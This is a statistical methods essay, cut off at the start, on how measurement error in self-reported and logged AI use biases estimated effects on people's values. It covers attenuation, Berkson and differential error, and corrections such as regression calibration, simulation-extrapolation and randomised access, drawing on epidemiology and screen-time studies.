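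The example also assumes that the relation is a straight line and that the errors are unrelated to the true dose, the outcome and anything else that affects values. Errors this large can't be entirely unrelated to the true dose. If people averaged 6 hours a week and their reports followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10.5, more than a quarter of them would have to report less than zero hours. Light users can overestimate by a lot but underestimate only by a little. The National Cancer Institute describes a similar pattern in dietary reports, where people who eat little tend to report too much and people who eat a lot tend to report too little.

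The slope of 0.007 is sensitive to this assumption. If the reports still correlated with true hours at 0.38 but had a standard deviation of 4, the same as the true hours, the estimated slope would be 0.019. The correlation of 0.076 and the sample of 1,360 would not change, because a correlation doesn't depend on the scale of the reports. This makes those two figures more dependable than the slope.

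The browsing study's 0.329 is the only correlation available for AI use in the same individuals, but it can't simply replace the 0.38, because it is a rank correlation and the reliability ratio depends on the actual amounts. Rank and ordinary correlations can differ greatly when a few people account for most of the use. Suppose four people use AI for 1, 2, 3 and 4 minutes a week but report 4, 3, 2 and 1, while a fifth uses it for ten hours and reports exactly that. The rank correlation is zero, but the ordinary correlation is almost 1. If both measures followed a bell curve, a rank correlation of 0.329 would correspond to an ordinary one of about 0.34, but AI use is much more uneven than that.

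A reliability ratio also does not carry over from one sample to another. The National Cancer Institute warns that random errors may be similar in two studies while the spread of true exposure is very different. With the same errors, the reports in the example would have a reliability ratio of 0.40 if the standard deviation of true hours were 8 instead of 4, and 0.04 if it were 2.

Even a perfect log can have low reliability if it covers too short a time. Suppose the outcome depends on people's average use over 24 weeks, but the researcher has only one week of records. If each person's weekly hours vary around their own average as much as the averages vary between people, the reliability ratio of one week is 0.5, and the estimated slope is half as steep as it should be. Four weeks of records would raise the ratio to 0.8, provided each week's deviation from a person's average was unrelated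 to the next week's.

### Giving everyone their department's average

A researcher studying a company may know how much each department uses AI but not how much each employee does. The obvious solution is to assign every employee their department's average. In this hypothetical company, each hour of actual AI use shifts an employee's values by exactly 0.05 standard deviations.

| Department | True hours of its two employees | Hours assigned to both | Their value shifts | Average shift |
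|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 0 and 4 | 2 | 0 and 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Sales | 4 and 8 | 6 | 0.2 and 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Engineering | 8 and 12 | 10 | 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.5 |

All six assigned doses are wrong by two hours. But from legal to engineering, the assigned dose rises by 8 hours and the average shift rises by 0.4, so the slope is still 0.05.

This is Berkson error, and it reverses the classical relation:

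true dose = assigned dose + deviation

People's true doses scatter around the assigned dose, and the deviations are unrelated to it. Within each department, employees who use AI more than average cancel out those who use it less. In the earlier formula, the covariance of the assigned dose with the value shift is the true slope times the variance of the assigned dose, so dividing by that variance gives the true slope. In Arslan's simulations of Berkson error, the estimated slopes averaged 0.802 against a true slope of 0.8, and 96% of the confidence intervals contained the true value.

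Using department averages still makes the estimate less precise. The two employees in legal have the same assigned dose but different value shifts, and that difference becomes unexplained scatter. If department averages correlated with true hours at 0.38 in the larger example, the study would need as many people as one using self-reports.

| Dose used | Estimated slope | Correlation with value shift | People needed |
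|---|---|---|---|
| True hours | 0.050 | 0.20 | 200 |
| Self-reports with classical error | 0.007 | 0.076 | 1,360 |
| Department averages with Berkson error | 0.050 | 0.076 | 1,360 |

Researchers who study workplace hazards often use group averages of this kind. *Adjusting for Berkson error in exposure in ordinary and conditional logistic regression* describes job exposure matrices, which estimate workers' past exposures from their jobs. A dose predicted from someone's age and occupation also has Berkson error, as long as the prediction equation suits the people in the study.

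The averages have to be accurate, however. Butland and colleagues simulated studies of air pollution and deaths in which each region was assigned the average reading of its monitors. With five or ten monitors per region there was little bias, but with only one the slope shrank by 6% to 38%, depending on the pollutant and the setting. Estimating a department's average by asking one employee would likewise reintroduce classical error.

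Department averages also make confounding harder to deal with. Lawyers and engineers differ in more than their use of AI, and a study based on averages can't compare colleagues within a department. The slope is also unbiased only when the relation is a straight line and the deviations are as described. Goldman, Mulholland and colleagues (2011), in *Impact of exposure measurement error in air pollution epidemiology*, found that Berkson-type error made the estimated effects too large in their model of pollution and health.

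### Errors that many people share

So far each person's error has been independent of everyone else's, but some errors affect many people at once. Suppose a researcher converts message counts to hours by assuming three minutes per message, when the true figure is a minute and a half. Everyone's measured dose doubles, so the slope per hour halves, from 0.05 to 0.025. If the researcher had assumed 45 seconds, the slope would have doubled to 0.10.

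Multiplying every dose by the same number doesn't change the correlation or the p-value, so nothing in the data will reveal the mistake, and adding more people won't average it out.

Radiation researchers have studied this problem closely. *Shared Dosimetry Error in Epidemiological Dose-Response Analyses* (Stram, Preston and colleagues, 2015) discusses a study of thyroid disease near Hanford, a US nuclear site that released radioactive iodine in the 1940s and 1950s. Nobody knows exactly how much iodine escaped, and an error in that total affects everyone's estimated dose. People who drank cow's milk share further errors, because their doses also depend on how much iodine passed into the milk. To represent the uncertainty, a computer program generated 100 possible sets of doses for the whole study population.

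AI doses could have a similar structure. An error in the minutes per message would affect everyone, while an error in the figure for voice messages would affect only voice users. The second is a bigger problem because it shifts one group's doses relative to everyone else's. If voice users' values also shifted more or less than other people's for unrelated reasons, the error would change the slope in a way that no single multiplier describes.

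Stram and colleagues conclude that a researcher who ignores shared error can still validly test whether there is any effect, but will overestimate the study's power and report confidence intervals that are too narrow. If the analysis gives an interval of 0.03 to 0.07 for the slope, and the conversion could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the true slope could be anywhere from about 0.015 to 0.14. This wider interval still excludes zero, and most of the extra width is at the upper end.

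### Is the estimate conservative?

Researchers who find an effect despite a poor measure of dose often argue that the error only makes their estimate conservative, so the true effect must be larger. That conclusion needs four premises:

1. The errors in the dose are classical.
2. The relation is a straight line, and the analysis doesn't adjust for other variables that are themselves poorly measured.
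3. Nothing else, such as confounding, exaggerates the slope.
4. The researchers would have reported the result whatever its size.

If all four hold, the estimated slope is on average flatter than the true one. But van Smeden and colleagues stress that this average is over many repeated studies, and any single study can overestimate the effect by chance.

The fourth premise matters because of that chance variation. In a study of 50 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.28 to be statistically significant. The true correlation in the example is 0.20, and the noisy reports lower the expected correlation to 0.076. Every significant positive result from such a study would overstate the true correlation by at least 40%, even though random error shrinks correlations on average. If journals publish only the significant results, readers will see only overestimates. The slope per hour would probably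 still be too low, at around 0.03 instead of 0.05, so whether the estimate is conservative can depend on whether the researchers report the correlation or the slope.

The first two premises are doubtful for most self-reported AI use. *Challenges and pitfalls in analyzing, reporting, and interpreting health effects* lists exceptions to the rule, including studies that take both exposure and outcome from the same questionnaire. In some of these cases, error can make the slope too steep. The defence is most convincing for a large study, planned in advance, in which error comes mainly from ordinary week-to-week variation in accurately logged use.

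It also works only for researchers who claim an effect. If a company reports that heavy users' values barely changed, attenuation favours that conclusion, and a noisier measure of dose would make the company's product look safer.

### Null results

Classical error in a single dose makes false negatives more likely but doesn't create false positives. If the true slope is zero, multiplying it by any reliability ratio still gives zero. Bennett and colleagues note that the statistical test remains valid but loses power.

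In a study of 200 people where the true slope is 0.05, researchers would have an 81% chance of detecting the effect if they used true hours, but only a 19% chance if they used the noisy reports. With the noisy reports, a null result would be only slightly more likely if there were no effect (95%) than if there were one (81%).

Someone who starts out 50% confident that there is no effect should become about 54% confident after a null result from a study that measures hours with random error. The same result from a study with true hours should make them about 83% confident.

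The confidence interval can make a weak null result look strong if readers take it to describe the slope per true hour, when it describes the slope per reported hour. If the study with noisy reports estimated a slope of zero, its 95% interval would run from about −0.013 to 0.013. That result would not rule out a true slope of 0.05, because the noise would shrink the expected estimate to 0.007.

A null result from a much larger study would be better evidence. With 10,000 people, researchers would detect a true slope of 0.05 about 98% of the time even if reports correlated with true hours at only 0.20.

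## How other errors bend, reverse or invent a slope

Random error in a single dose flattens the slope on average. Errors that depend on how much a person uses AI, or on how much their values changed, can also make the slope steeper, turn it negative or produce a slope where AI has no effect. The examples below use the same true hours as before (standard deviation 4, variance 16). Unless stated otherwise, each true hour goes with a value shift of 0.05 standard deviations.

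### Reports that are too close together

If light users overstate their hours and heavy users understate them, reported hours cover a narrower range than true hours. Suppose people average 6 hours a week and report half their true hours plus 3, with a random error that has a variance of 1. Someone who uses AI for 2 hours reports about 4, and someone who uses it for 14 reports about 10.

Halving the hours cuts their variance from 16 to 4, and the random error raises it to 5. The covariance of hours with value shift halves from 0.8 to 0.4. The estimated slope is therefore 0.4 ÷ 5, or 0.08, which is 1.6 times the true slope. It is steeper because the same difference in values now corresponds to fewer reported hours. The correlation still falls slightly, from 0.20 to 0.18.

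If the errors are unrelated to the outcome, a general formula shows whether the compression or the noise has the larger effect:

estimated slope = true slope × (correlation of reports with true hours)² ÷ (reported hours per true hour)

In the example, this is 0.05 × 0.8 ÷ 0.5 = 0.08. The slope is too steep only when the squared correlation is larger than the number of reported hours per true hour.

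Real reports are compressed, but they are probably too noisy for this to happen often. *Associations between Self-Reports and Device-Reports of Social Networking Site Use* (Burnell, George and colleagues, 2021) compared 1,585 US students' estimates with the screen-time figures on their iPhones. For each extra logged minute on an app, students reported between 0.53 (Facebook) and 0.83 (Twitter) extra minutes. If we treat the paper's standardised coefficients of 0.43 to 0.50 as correlations, slopes based on these reports would be 27% to 40% of their true size. Without the compression, the same correlations would give 18% to 25%.

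Some of this compression may arise because the logs covered one week, while students reported their daily use in general. A student whose use was unusually heavy that week would appear to under-report.

Wu-Ouyang and Chan (2022), in *Overestimating or underestimating communication findings?*, asked participants about the same seven days that their phones had recorded and still found compression. Among the 777 participants, who were graduates aged 18 to 35 in China, those with above-median phone use were more likely to under-report it and those below the median to over-report it. The published figures imply that reported hours rose by about 0.48 for each logged hour, and the formula then gives a slope about two thirds of its true size. They also cite a study in which heavy users over-reported instead, which would flatten the slope further.

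### When the outcome affects the report

Differential error is error in the dose that depends on the outcome. Suppose AI use has no effect on values, so the true slope is zero. People whose values have changed may look for an explanation and remember more AI use than there was. If they report 2 extra hours for each standard deviation of value shift, then:

variance of reported hours = 16 + 2² = 20

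covariance of reported hours with value shift = 2

estimated slope = 2 ÷ 20 = 0.10

This false slope is twice as steep as the real one in the earlier examples. The correlation is 0.45, so a study of only 40 people would have about an 80% chance of finding it.

Adding random noise weakens the false association but makes the two-hour bias behind it harder to spot, because the random errors are typically almost ten hours. With the noisy self-reports from the last section, the false slope would be 0.017 and the correlation 0.19, both more than twice what the real effect of 0.05 per hour produced there.

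The bias can also lower the slope. If people are uneasy about having changed and under-report their AI use by 2 hours for each standard deviation of value shift, a real slope of 0.05 becomes −0.07, even if their reports contain no other errors.

Most evidence on whether people make such errors concerns mood and phones rather than values and AI. In *The role of depression in the discrepancy between estimated and actual smartphone use*, Sewall and Parry (2021) studied 325 iPhone users. Depression was more strongly associated with estimated use than with logged use, and more strongly with overestimating than with underestimating. Burnell and colleagues found that students with more depressive symptoms overestimated their time on Instagram and Twitter by more than other students did.

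Two smaller studies found no such pattern. Johannes, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Objective, Subjective, and Accurate Reporting of Social Media Use*, asked 96 students each evening for five days how long they had spent on social media. The students generally overestimated, but the size of the error was not clearly related to their personality, mood or well-being. Griffiths, Halliwell and colleagues (2026), in *Self‐Reported Versus Objectively Logged Social Media Use*, compared 103 people's answers with their TikTok records and found no sign that the two matched better or worse for people with an eating disorder.

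These null results are compatible with a modest bias, because Johannes and colleagues could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.28 or more between people, and Griffiths and colleagues warn that their study had limited power. The bias may also depend on the question asked. People can partly reconstruct the day they have just had, but may answer a question about typical use from their idea of what kind of user they are. Someone who thinks of themselves as "changed by AI" could easily overestimate their use in a typical week.

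Logs are less prone to this error, but people whose views have changed may be more likely to delete the conversations that changed them, which would lower their logged dose.

### The same analysis with reports and logs

Researchers can test for differential error by running the same analysis twice, once with reported use and once with logged use. If the log is accurate and the reports differ from it only by random error, reported use should have a weaker correlation with the outcome:

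expected correlation for reports = correlation for logs × correlation between reports and logs

Shaw, Ellis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Smartphone "Use"*, collected both measures from 199 iPhone users, for hours of use and for daily phone pickups. Mok and Anderson (2021), in *The Complementary Nature of Perceived and Actual Time Spent Online*, asked 131 players on the chess site Lichess to guess how much they had played in a month, and checked the answers against the site's public game records. The last column of the table shows the formula's results for these studies and the one from China. Positive numbers mean more use goes with more problems.

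| Study and measure of use | Outcome | Reported use | Logged use | Expected for reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu-Ouyang and Chan, hours | Problems blamed on phones | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Wu-Ouyang and Chan, hours | Depression | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Shaw and colleagues, hours | Depression | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Shaw and colleagues, pickups | Depression | −0.10 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Mok and Anderson, hours | Problems blamed on chess | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.22 |

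In all four comparisons of hours, reported use has a stronger correlation than random error would produce. The excess is small enough to be chance in the chess study, and possibly in the study by Shaw and colleagues, but it is harder to attribute to chance in the study from China. When Wu-Ouyang and Chan put both measures into one regression, reported time still predicted depression, loneliness and problems blamed on phones, while logged time predicted none of them. Purely random error in the reports could not produce this result if the log were accurate.

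The direct comparison is less clear, because the difference between the correlations for reported and logged time was statistically significant only for problems blamed on phones, and only just (z = 1.99). That outcome covers problems such as neck pain or poor sleep "because of using too much phone", so people who believe they overuse their phone are likely both to report more of these problems and to give a high estimate of their phone time.

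The choice of measure can reverse the sign of a correlation, as it did for phone pickups in the study by Shaw and colleagues. People with more logged pickups were slightly more depressed, but people who reported more pickups were, if anything, slightly less depressed. The correlation for reported pickups (−0.10) could be due to chance on its own, but it differed significantly from the correlation for logged pickups.

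The studies disagree most about logged use. In the chess study, logged use predicted problems about as well as reported use did, but in the study from China it predicted almost nothing. Johannes and colleagues found no clear link between well-being and either measure. One reason may be that Mok and Anderson's log covered exactly the activity that players were asked to blame or praise, while total phone use includes maps, work and films. *Smartphone use in a large US adult population* (Winbush, McDuff and colleagues, 2025) also found little evidence of strong links between logged phone use and well-being among more than 10,000 adults, so small samples can't fully explain the weak results for phones.

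Reports may also contain real information that logs lack. In the chess study, reported time on the heaviest day explained about 14% of the variation in problems and logged time over the month about 12%, but together they explained 23%. Mok and Anderson conclude that researchers should use both. However, the reports covered a peak dose and the logs a total, so some of the gain may come from combining those two quantities. The game records also leave out time spent watching games or waiting for an opponent, which players may have included in their answers.

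In a study of 495 adolescents, *Examining measurement discrepancies in adolescent screen media activity*, Zhao, Han and colleagues (2025) found that reported and logged social media use had almost the same relation to aggression and rule-breaking (0.06 and 0.07). But only reported use was significantly related to symptoms such as anxiety and withdrawal. Parents rated the symptoms, which makes it less likely that a child's mood on the day affected both the reported use and the symptom ratings. However, the reports covered a year and the logs only three weeks, so the two measures may differ because the children's habits had changed.

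Earlier research suggested that self-reports make links look weaker, which would make published findings conservative. Wu-Ouyang and Chan rechecked one such study of phone use with a stricter test and found that most of its differences between self-reports and logs were not significant.

Scores for problematic use are a poor substitute for a record of heavy use, and they also correlate much more strongly with distress than logged use does. In the study by Shaw and colleagues, scores on a smartphone addiction scale correlated with depression at 0.41, compared with 0.16 for logged hours. *Social Media Detox and Youth Mental Health* reports a similar gap, with 0.48 for a problematic-use scale and about 0.15 for logged measures. A researcher who used "I rely on AI too much" as the dose would probably find a strong relation with many outcomes, but that relation would largely reflect how people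 feel about their use.

### An accurate measure of the wrong thing

Total hours may be a poor measure of dose even if the log is perfect. Suppose each value-laden hour shifts values by 0.3 standard deviations and neutral hours have no effect. Value-laden hours have a variance of 1 and neutral hours have a variance of 9.

If the two kinds of hours are unrelated, neutral hours act like classical error. The variance of total hours is 10, of which 1 comes from the hours that matter, so the slope on total hours is 0.3 × 1 ÷ 10, or 0.03, a tenth of the true slope.

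But people who use AI heavily for neutral tasks may use it less for personal ones. Suppose the covariance between the two kinds of hours is −2. Then:

variance of total hours = 1 + 9 − (2 × 2) = 6

covariance of total hours with value-laden hours = 1 − 2 = −1

slope on total hours = 0.3 × (−1 ÷ 6) = −0.05

The slope is now negative and about a sixth as steep as the true slope. People with more total hours tend to have fewer value-laden hours, so their values change less. A study of about 520 people would have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant result in the wrong direction, and a larger study would be more likely to find one.

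The slope changes sign when the covariance between the two kinds of use is negative and larger in size than the variance of value-laden hours, which here means below −1. That requires only a moderate correlation of −0.33. At a covariance of exactly −1, the slope would be zero, and heavy and light users would seem to change by the same amount. The three invented chatbot users are an extreme case, because the programmer has the most hours and the fewest value-laden messages.

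### How error hides a threshold

Measurement error can also change the shape of the relation. Suppose the first 8 hours of AI use each week have no effect on values, and each additional hour shifts them by 0.1 standard deviations. True hours follow a bell curve with an average of 6 and a variance of 16, and reported hours include random error with the same variance.

| Hours a week | Shift among people who truly use AI this much | Average shift among people who report this much |
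|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| 14 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| 18 | 1.00 | 0.41 |

Plotted against true hours, the shift bends sharply at 8, but against reported hours it rises gently from the start. This is because some people who report 6 hours really use AI for 10 or more. Many who report 14 hours use it for much less. A researcher looking for a safe amount of AI use would miss the threshold and conclude that even light use has a small effect.

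Rhomberg, Goodman and colleagues (2011), in *Linear low-dose extrapolation for noncancer health effects is the exception*, use this argument in a dispute about chemicals and air pollution. They argue that when human studies show harm at very low exposures, measurement error is a more likely explanation than the absence of a threshold. Several of them worked for consultancies or industry, which may benefit if regulators accept that low exposures are safe. The mathematical point holds regardless, but a smooth curve in noisy data doesn't show whether a threshold exists, because relations with and without one can both look smooth.

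### How error flattens the top of a curve

Errors that grow with the dose can make a straight line level off. Such errors are likely when people misjudge their hours by some proportion. Someone who reports double their true hours overestimates by 2 hours if they use AI for 2 hours, and by 10 if they use it for 10. The highest reports therefore tend to contain the largest overestimates.

Suppose true hours still have an average of 6 and a variance of 16, but now have a long tail of heavy users. Suppose also that reports are typically too high or too low by a factor of about 1.8, and that each true hour shifts values by 0.05 standard deviations.

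| Reported hours | Average true hours | Average value shift |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.5 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 5.5 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 0.39 |
| 20 | 10.9 | 0.55 |

The slope is about 0.034 per hour between 2 and 5 reported hours, but only about 0.016 between 10 and 20. A researcher could mistake this flattening for habituation.

Reports that bunch together at the top can have the opposite effect. In the study by Burnell and colleagues, reported Facebook use rose by 0.92 minutes for each logged minute among lighter users and by 0.71 among heavier users. If heavy users' reports differ less than their actual use does, the curve can look too steep at the top, because the same change in outcome is plotted over a narrower range of use. Whether a curve bends up or down at the top may therefore depend on how people misjudge their use.

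### A simulation of uranium miners

Errors can distort a cumulative dose more if they repeat over time. Hoffmann, Laurier and colleagues (2018), in *Shared and unshared exposure measurement error in occupational cohort studies*, simulated such errors using the exposure records of 5,086 French uranium miners. Radon, a radioactive gas, causes lung cancer, but in the miners' actual records the estimated risk rises less steeply at high exposures. The simulation tested whether measurement error could produce that pattern.

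The miners' exposure records improved over time. Experts later reconstructed the exposures for 1945 to 1955. Starting in 1956, measurements at work sites provided estimates for groups of miners, and starting in 1983, each miner wore a personal device. Exposures fell sharply over the same decades, so the largest exposures are the least certain.

Hoffmann and colleagues simulated lung cancer deaths from a known curve, then analysed them using exposures that contained errors. The curve was log-linear, so each extra unit of exposure multiplied the death rate by the same factor. Its slope on the log scale was 2 per 100 units of exposure.

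| Error in the exposures | Slope below 100 units | Slope above 100 units |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.98 | 1.96 |
| Independent from year to year | 2.21 | 0.92 |
| Shared, from imprecise group measurements | 2.50 | 0.31 |
| Shared, from miners' own working habits | 2.33 | 0.40 |

With shared errors, the estimated slope was about six to eight times as steep at low exposures as at high exposures, although the true slope was constant. The estimate at low exposures was also steeper than the true slope, which made small exposures look more dangerous than they were.

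Errors that recurred year after year for the same miner did the most damage. Some miners, for example, took their breaks away from the strong ventilation draught, where there was more radon, so their exposure was above their group's estimate every year. Repeated errors like these add up in a total, whereas independent errors partly cancel out. If someone's weekly AI hours are typically wrong by 2 hours and the errors are independent, their total over 24 weeks is typically wrong by about 10 hours. If the same error recurs every week, for example because they always leave a chatbot open in a tab, the total is wrong by 48 hours.

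The size of the distortion also depended on the statistical model. When Hoffmann and colleagues repeated the simulation with a risk that rose in a straight line instead of multiplying, the curve did not flatten notably, and the estimates for low and high exposures had wide, overlapping intervals. A study that relates AI use to a score on a values questionnaire would usually fit a straight line, so it is closer to this milder case.

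When the simulation's true curve was log-linear and the errors were shared, the straight-line model fitted the data better in at least 99 of the 100 simulated data sets, so error can lead researchers to choose the wrong shape. The miners' largest exposures came first, when records were worst. Many people's AI use has grown, so their largest exposures would be the most recent and perhaps the best recorded. Lapsed users, whose heaviest use came first, are more like the miners.

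### Splitting people into light and heavy users

Researchers often compare "light" users with "heavy" ones to avoid choosing a curve, but errors in the hours used to form the groups carry over into the comparison. If true hours follow a bell curve with a variance of 16 and the researcher splits people at the average, heavy users have 6.4 more hours than light users, and their values shift by 0.32 standard deviations more. If the researcher instead splits people by noisy reports that correlate with true hours at 0.38, the groups differ by only 2.4 true hours and 0.12 standard deviations of value shift.

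Splitting people this way also discards the differences within each group. The study with noisy reports would need about 2,100 people instead of 1,360 if it split them into two groups.

A fixed cut-off also puts some people in the wrong group if people generally report too little or too much. The Gazette, a British newspaper, described a study of 238 iPhone users in which 92 counted as heavy users by their phones' records, but only 52 by their own estimates.

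Verbal categories can hide even larger differences. Among the people who told Griffiths and colleagues they "sometimes" used TikTok in the past month, one had received 99 videos and another 19,526. Treating "rarely", "sometimes" and "often" as equal steps would produce a slope, but nobody could say how much extra use each step represented.

### A badly measured confounder

A study that measures AI use perfectly can still get the slope wrong if it measures a confounder badly. Suppose AI has no effect on values, but curious people both use AI more and change their minds more. Also suppose that curiosity correlates with weekly hours of AI use at 0.5, and that each standard deviation of curiosity goes with a value shift of 0.4 standard deviations.

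Without adjustment, the estimated slope for AI use is 0.05 per hour, the same as the real effect in the earlier examples. Adjusting for a perfect measure of curiosity would bring it to zero. If the researcher has only a short questionnaire with a reliability ratio of 0.5, the adjustment removes less than half of the false slope and leaves 0.029. The researcher could truthfully report having controlled for curiosity, and a larger sample would only make the remaining slope look more certain.

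## Correcting a slope for measurement error

A researcher who knows how large the errors in a dose are can often correct much of the resulting bias in the slope, but few try. *Methods for adjusting for covariate measurement error in flexible modelling* (Sedki, Perperoglou and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of high-impact journals in 2016 in which 44% of papers mentioned measurement error and about 3% investigated or corrected it. Every correction needs some data beyond the main survey and relies on an assumption about the errors, and that assumption may be wrong.

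### Regression calibration

Regression calibration replaces each person's reported dose with a prediction of their true dose. In a survey of 5,000 people it would go like this:

1. All 5,000 report their weekly hours of AI use, answer background questions and complete the values questionnaire twice.
2. The researcher picks 300 of them at random and obtains complete logs of their use.
3. Among the 300, the researcher fits an equation that predicts logged hours from reported hours and background variables.
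4. The equation then gives a predicted dose for each of the 5,000.
5. The researcher estimates the slope of value shift on predicted hours.

The numbers from the earlier example show what this does. True hours average 6 with a standard deviation of 4, reports correlate with them at 0.38, and each true hour goes with a value shift of 0.05 standard deviations. Leaving out background variables, the 300 logs would give roughly this equation:

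predicted hours = 6 + 0.144 × (reported hours − 6)

Someone who reports 20 hours gets a predicted dose of 8.0 hours, and someone who reports none gets 5.1. The slope is 0.0072 on reported hours and 0.05 on predicted hours. Dividing 0.0072 by 0.144 also gives 0.05.

Background variables such as age and occupation can improve the predictions, but they have to appear in both equations. Keogh and White (2014), in *A toolkit for measurement error correction, with a focus on nutritional epidemiology*, stress that the prediction must include every variable that the main analysis adjusts for. Conversely, if occupation helps to predict hours but the researcher leaves it out of the main analysis, any difference in values between programmers and nurses will look like an effect of AI.

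The errors don't have to be classical. The equation from the 300 logs already allows for light users overstating their hours and heavy users understating them. But the method assumes the logs are accurate, so if they miss phone use, the predictions will too.

**The subsample must resemble the full survey.** The 0.144 depends on how much true use varies, and people willing to share their logs may be unusual, as donors of chat histories are. If true hours among the 300 had a standard deviation of 8 instead of the full survey's 4, with the same reporting errors, the equation would use 0.40 and the corrected slope would be 0.018, about a third of the true value. The researcher could notice this by comparing reported hours, which all 5,000 gave, because their standard deviation would be 12.6 in the subsample and 10.5 in the full survey.

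**The calibration is itself an estimate.** With 300 logs, the calibration estimate of 0.144 has a standard error of about 0.020. A researcher who treated it as exact would report a 95% interval of 0.032 to 0.068 for the corrected slope. Keogh and White give a formula that accounts for the uncertainty in the calibration, which widens the interval to 0.027 to 0.073. With only 50 logs, the interval would be about 0.012 to 0.088. Researchers can instead use bootstrapping, which means repeating both the calibration and the main analysis on many random resamples of the data and measuring how much the results vary.

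We could also estimate the slope from the 300 logged people alone. The interval would be about 0.022 to 0.078, only slightly wider than the corrected one. When reports are this noisy, thousands of them add little to a few hundred good logs. Efficient regression calibration weights each of the two estimates by its precision and averages them, which would cut the standard error by about a fifth here.

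**Regression calibration requires that the errors not depend on the outcome.** In the earlier example of differential error, it would raise the false slope from 0.017 to 0.125, although AI had no effect. Keogh and White describe two other methods that can handle such errors, moment reconstruction and multiple imputation. Both estimate each person's true dose from their outcome as well as their report, but they give less precise slopes. In Keogh and White's data on dietary fibre and bowel cancer, the standard error was 0.104 with regression calibration and at least 0.140 with the other two.

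### Asking the same people twice

Many researchers have no logs, but they can ask respondents the same question twice. If errors are classical and the errors in the two reports are unrelated, the correlation between the reports equals the reliability ratio. The researcher then divides the slope by that correlation to correct it.

Nab and Groenwold (2021), in *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation*, show this with blood pressure, which varies from one reading to the next. In a group of pregnant women, a single reading had a reliability of 0.6. The estimated rise in a blood marker of kidney function for each extra 10 units of pressure was 1.18 units before correction and 2.04 after.

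Self-reported AI use is harder, because people may make the same mistake both times. Someone who forgets voice conversations in March will probably forget them in April. That error makes the two reports agree, so it looks like reliability. If half of the error variance in the example repeats, two reports will correlate at 0.57, although the true reliability ratio is 0.144. The adjustment is simple when the researcher knows how much of the error repeats:

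reliability ratio = (correlation between reports − share that repeats) ÷ (1 − share that repeats)

| Assumed share of error variance that repeats | Reliability ratio | Corrected slope |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | 0.013 |
| A quarter | 0.43 | 0.017 |
| Half | 0.14 | 0.050 |

Repeated reports can't show which row is right, however many there are. Bennett and colleagues note that repeats deal only with random error, while systematic error requires a different, better instrument. Nutrition researchers have one for a few nutrients, because urine samples show how much protein, potassium and sodium people consumed. Keogh and White cite a comparison with seven-day food diaries in which the errors in two diaries correlated at between 0.52 and 0.58. In their fibre data, assuming a correlation of 0.5 instead of zero almost doubled the corrected estimate, from −0.286 to −0.549.

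The time between the two reports also matters. People asked again after a day may remember their first answer. If six months pass, their use may have changed, and the researcher would count that change as error.

Averaging repeated reports also cancels some of the noise. In the example, averaging four reports would raise the reliability ratio from 0.144 to 0.40 if their errors were independent, but only to 0.21 if half of the error variance came from error that was the same in all four reports.

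### Adding noise on purpose

Simulation-extrapolation relies on the fact that more measurement error makes the slope flatter. The researcher adds extra random error to the measured doses and re-estimates the slope, repeating this about 100 times for each of several amounts of added error. The researcher then fits a curve to the average slopes and extends it back to estimate the slope with no measurement error.

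The table applies this to a measure with a reliability ratio of 0.5 and a true slope of 0.05. The first row is the original data.

| Total error variance, relative to the original | Average slope |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 |
| 1.5 | 0.020 |
| 2 | 0.017 |
| 2.5 | 0.014 |
| 3 | 0.013 |

The estimated slope at zero error depends on the curve used for the extrapolation. A straight line gives 0.030, and the commonly used quadratic gives 0.037. A curve with the same form as the attenuation formula gives 0.050, which is correct. With the self-reports from the survey example, whose reliability ratio is 0.144, the quadratic would give only 0.013.

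In simulations, Nab and Groenwold found the same weakness. When they gave both methods the correct error variance, regression calibration was close to unbiased in most settings, while simulation-extrapolation estimates were typically off by 19%, almost always too close to zero. They recommend regression calibration for a straight-line relation.

The order reverses when the true relation is curved. Sedki and colleagues compared 23 combinations of correction and curve-fitting methods on 1,500 simulated data sets, whose true relations included thresholds, a plateau and a J-shape. The teams that wrote the correction code did not know the true shapes. Simulation-extrapolation, applied separately to each point along the curve, was the most accurate overall. With the same type of flexible curve, its typical squared error was less than half that of regression calibration, and about a fifth when the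 threshold lay above the median dose. Regression calibration did at least as well when the true curve levelled off. The researchers had expected simulation-extrapolation to come last and have not yet explained the result. Their simulated doses had reliability ratios of 0.5 or 0.67 and their smallest samples had 2,000 people, so the result may not hold for noisier reports of AI use or smaller samples.

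Both methods need an accurate estimate of the error variance, and Wu and colleagues warn that both can correct too little when many people share the same error. Radiation researchers instead use many possible sets of doses, like those generated for the Hanford study, and give more weight to the sets that fit the outcomes better. In a study of thyroid nodules near a nuclear test site in Kazakhstan, this method roughly quadrupled the estimated risk from internal radiation and cut the estimate for external radiation by 64%. The method would help less with a wrong figure for minutes per message, because researchers can't detect that mistake from the outcomes.

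### Randomising access

An instrumental variable is something that changes people's dose but has no other connection to the outcome. A random offer of access is the clearest example. The researcher divides the offer's effect on the outcome by its effect on use, as Velez and colleagues did to estimate the effect of hidden persuasion on the people it reached.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Directional AI Advice*, used this method at a public hospital in Sichuan, China. For a month in the summer of 2025, they randomly offered a medical chatbot to half of the patients who booked online with participating doctors. They linked the chatbot's usage logs to medical records. Patients used the chatbot before 998 of the 5,828 visits for which it was offered (17.1%), and nobody in the control group could open it.

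| Outcome | Effect of the offer | Effect of use |
|---|---|---|
| Any prescription | −4.6 points | −27 points |
| Any diagnostic test | +2.7 points | +16 points |
| Return visit within two weeks | −1.2 points | −7 points |

Dividing 4.6 by 0.171 gives 27. The outcomes are medical decisions, but the arithmetic would be the same for a values questionnaire. The effect of the offer doesn't depend on any measure of use, so errors in the logs can only affect the last column.

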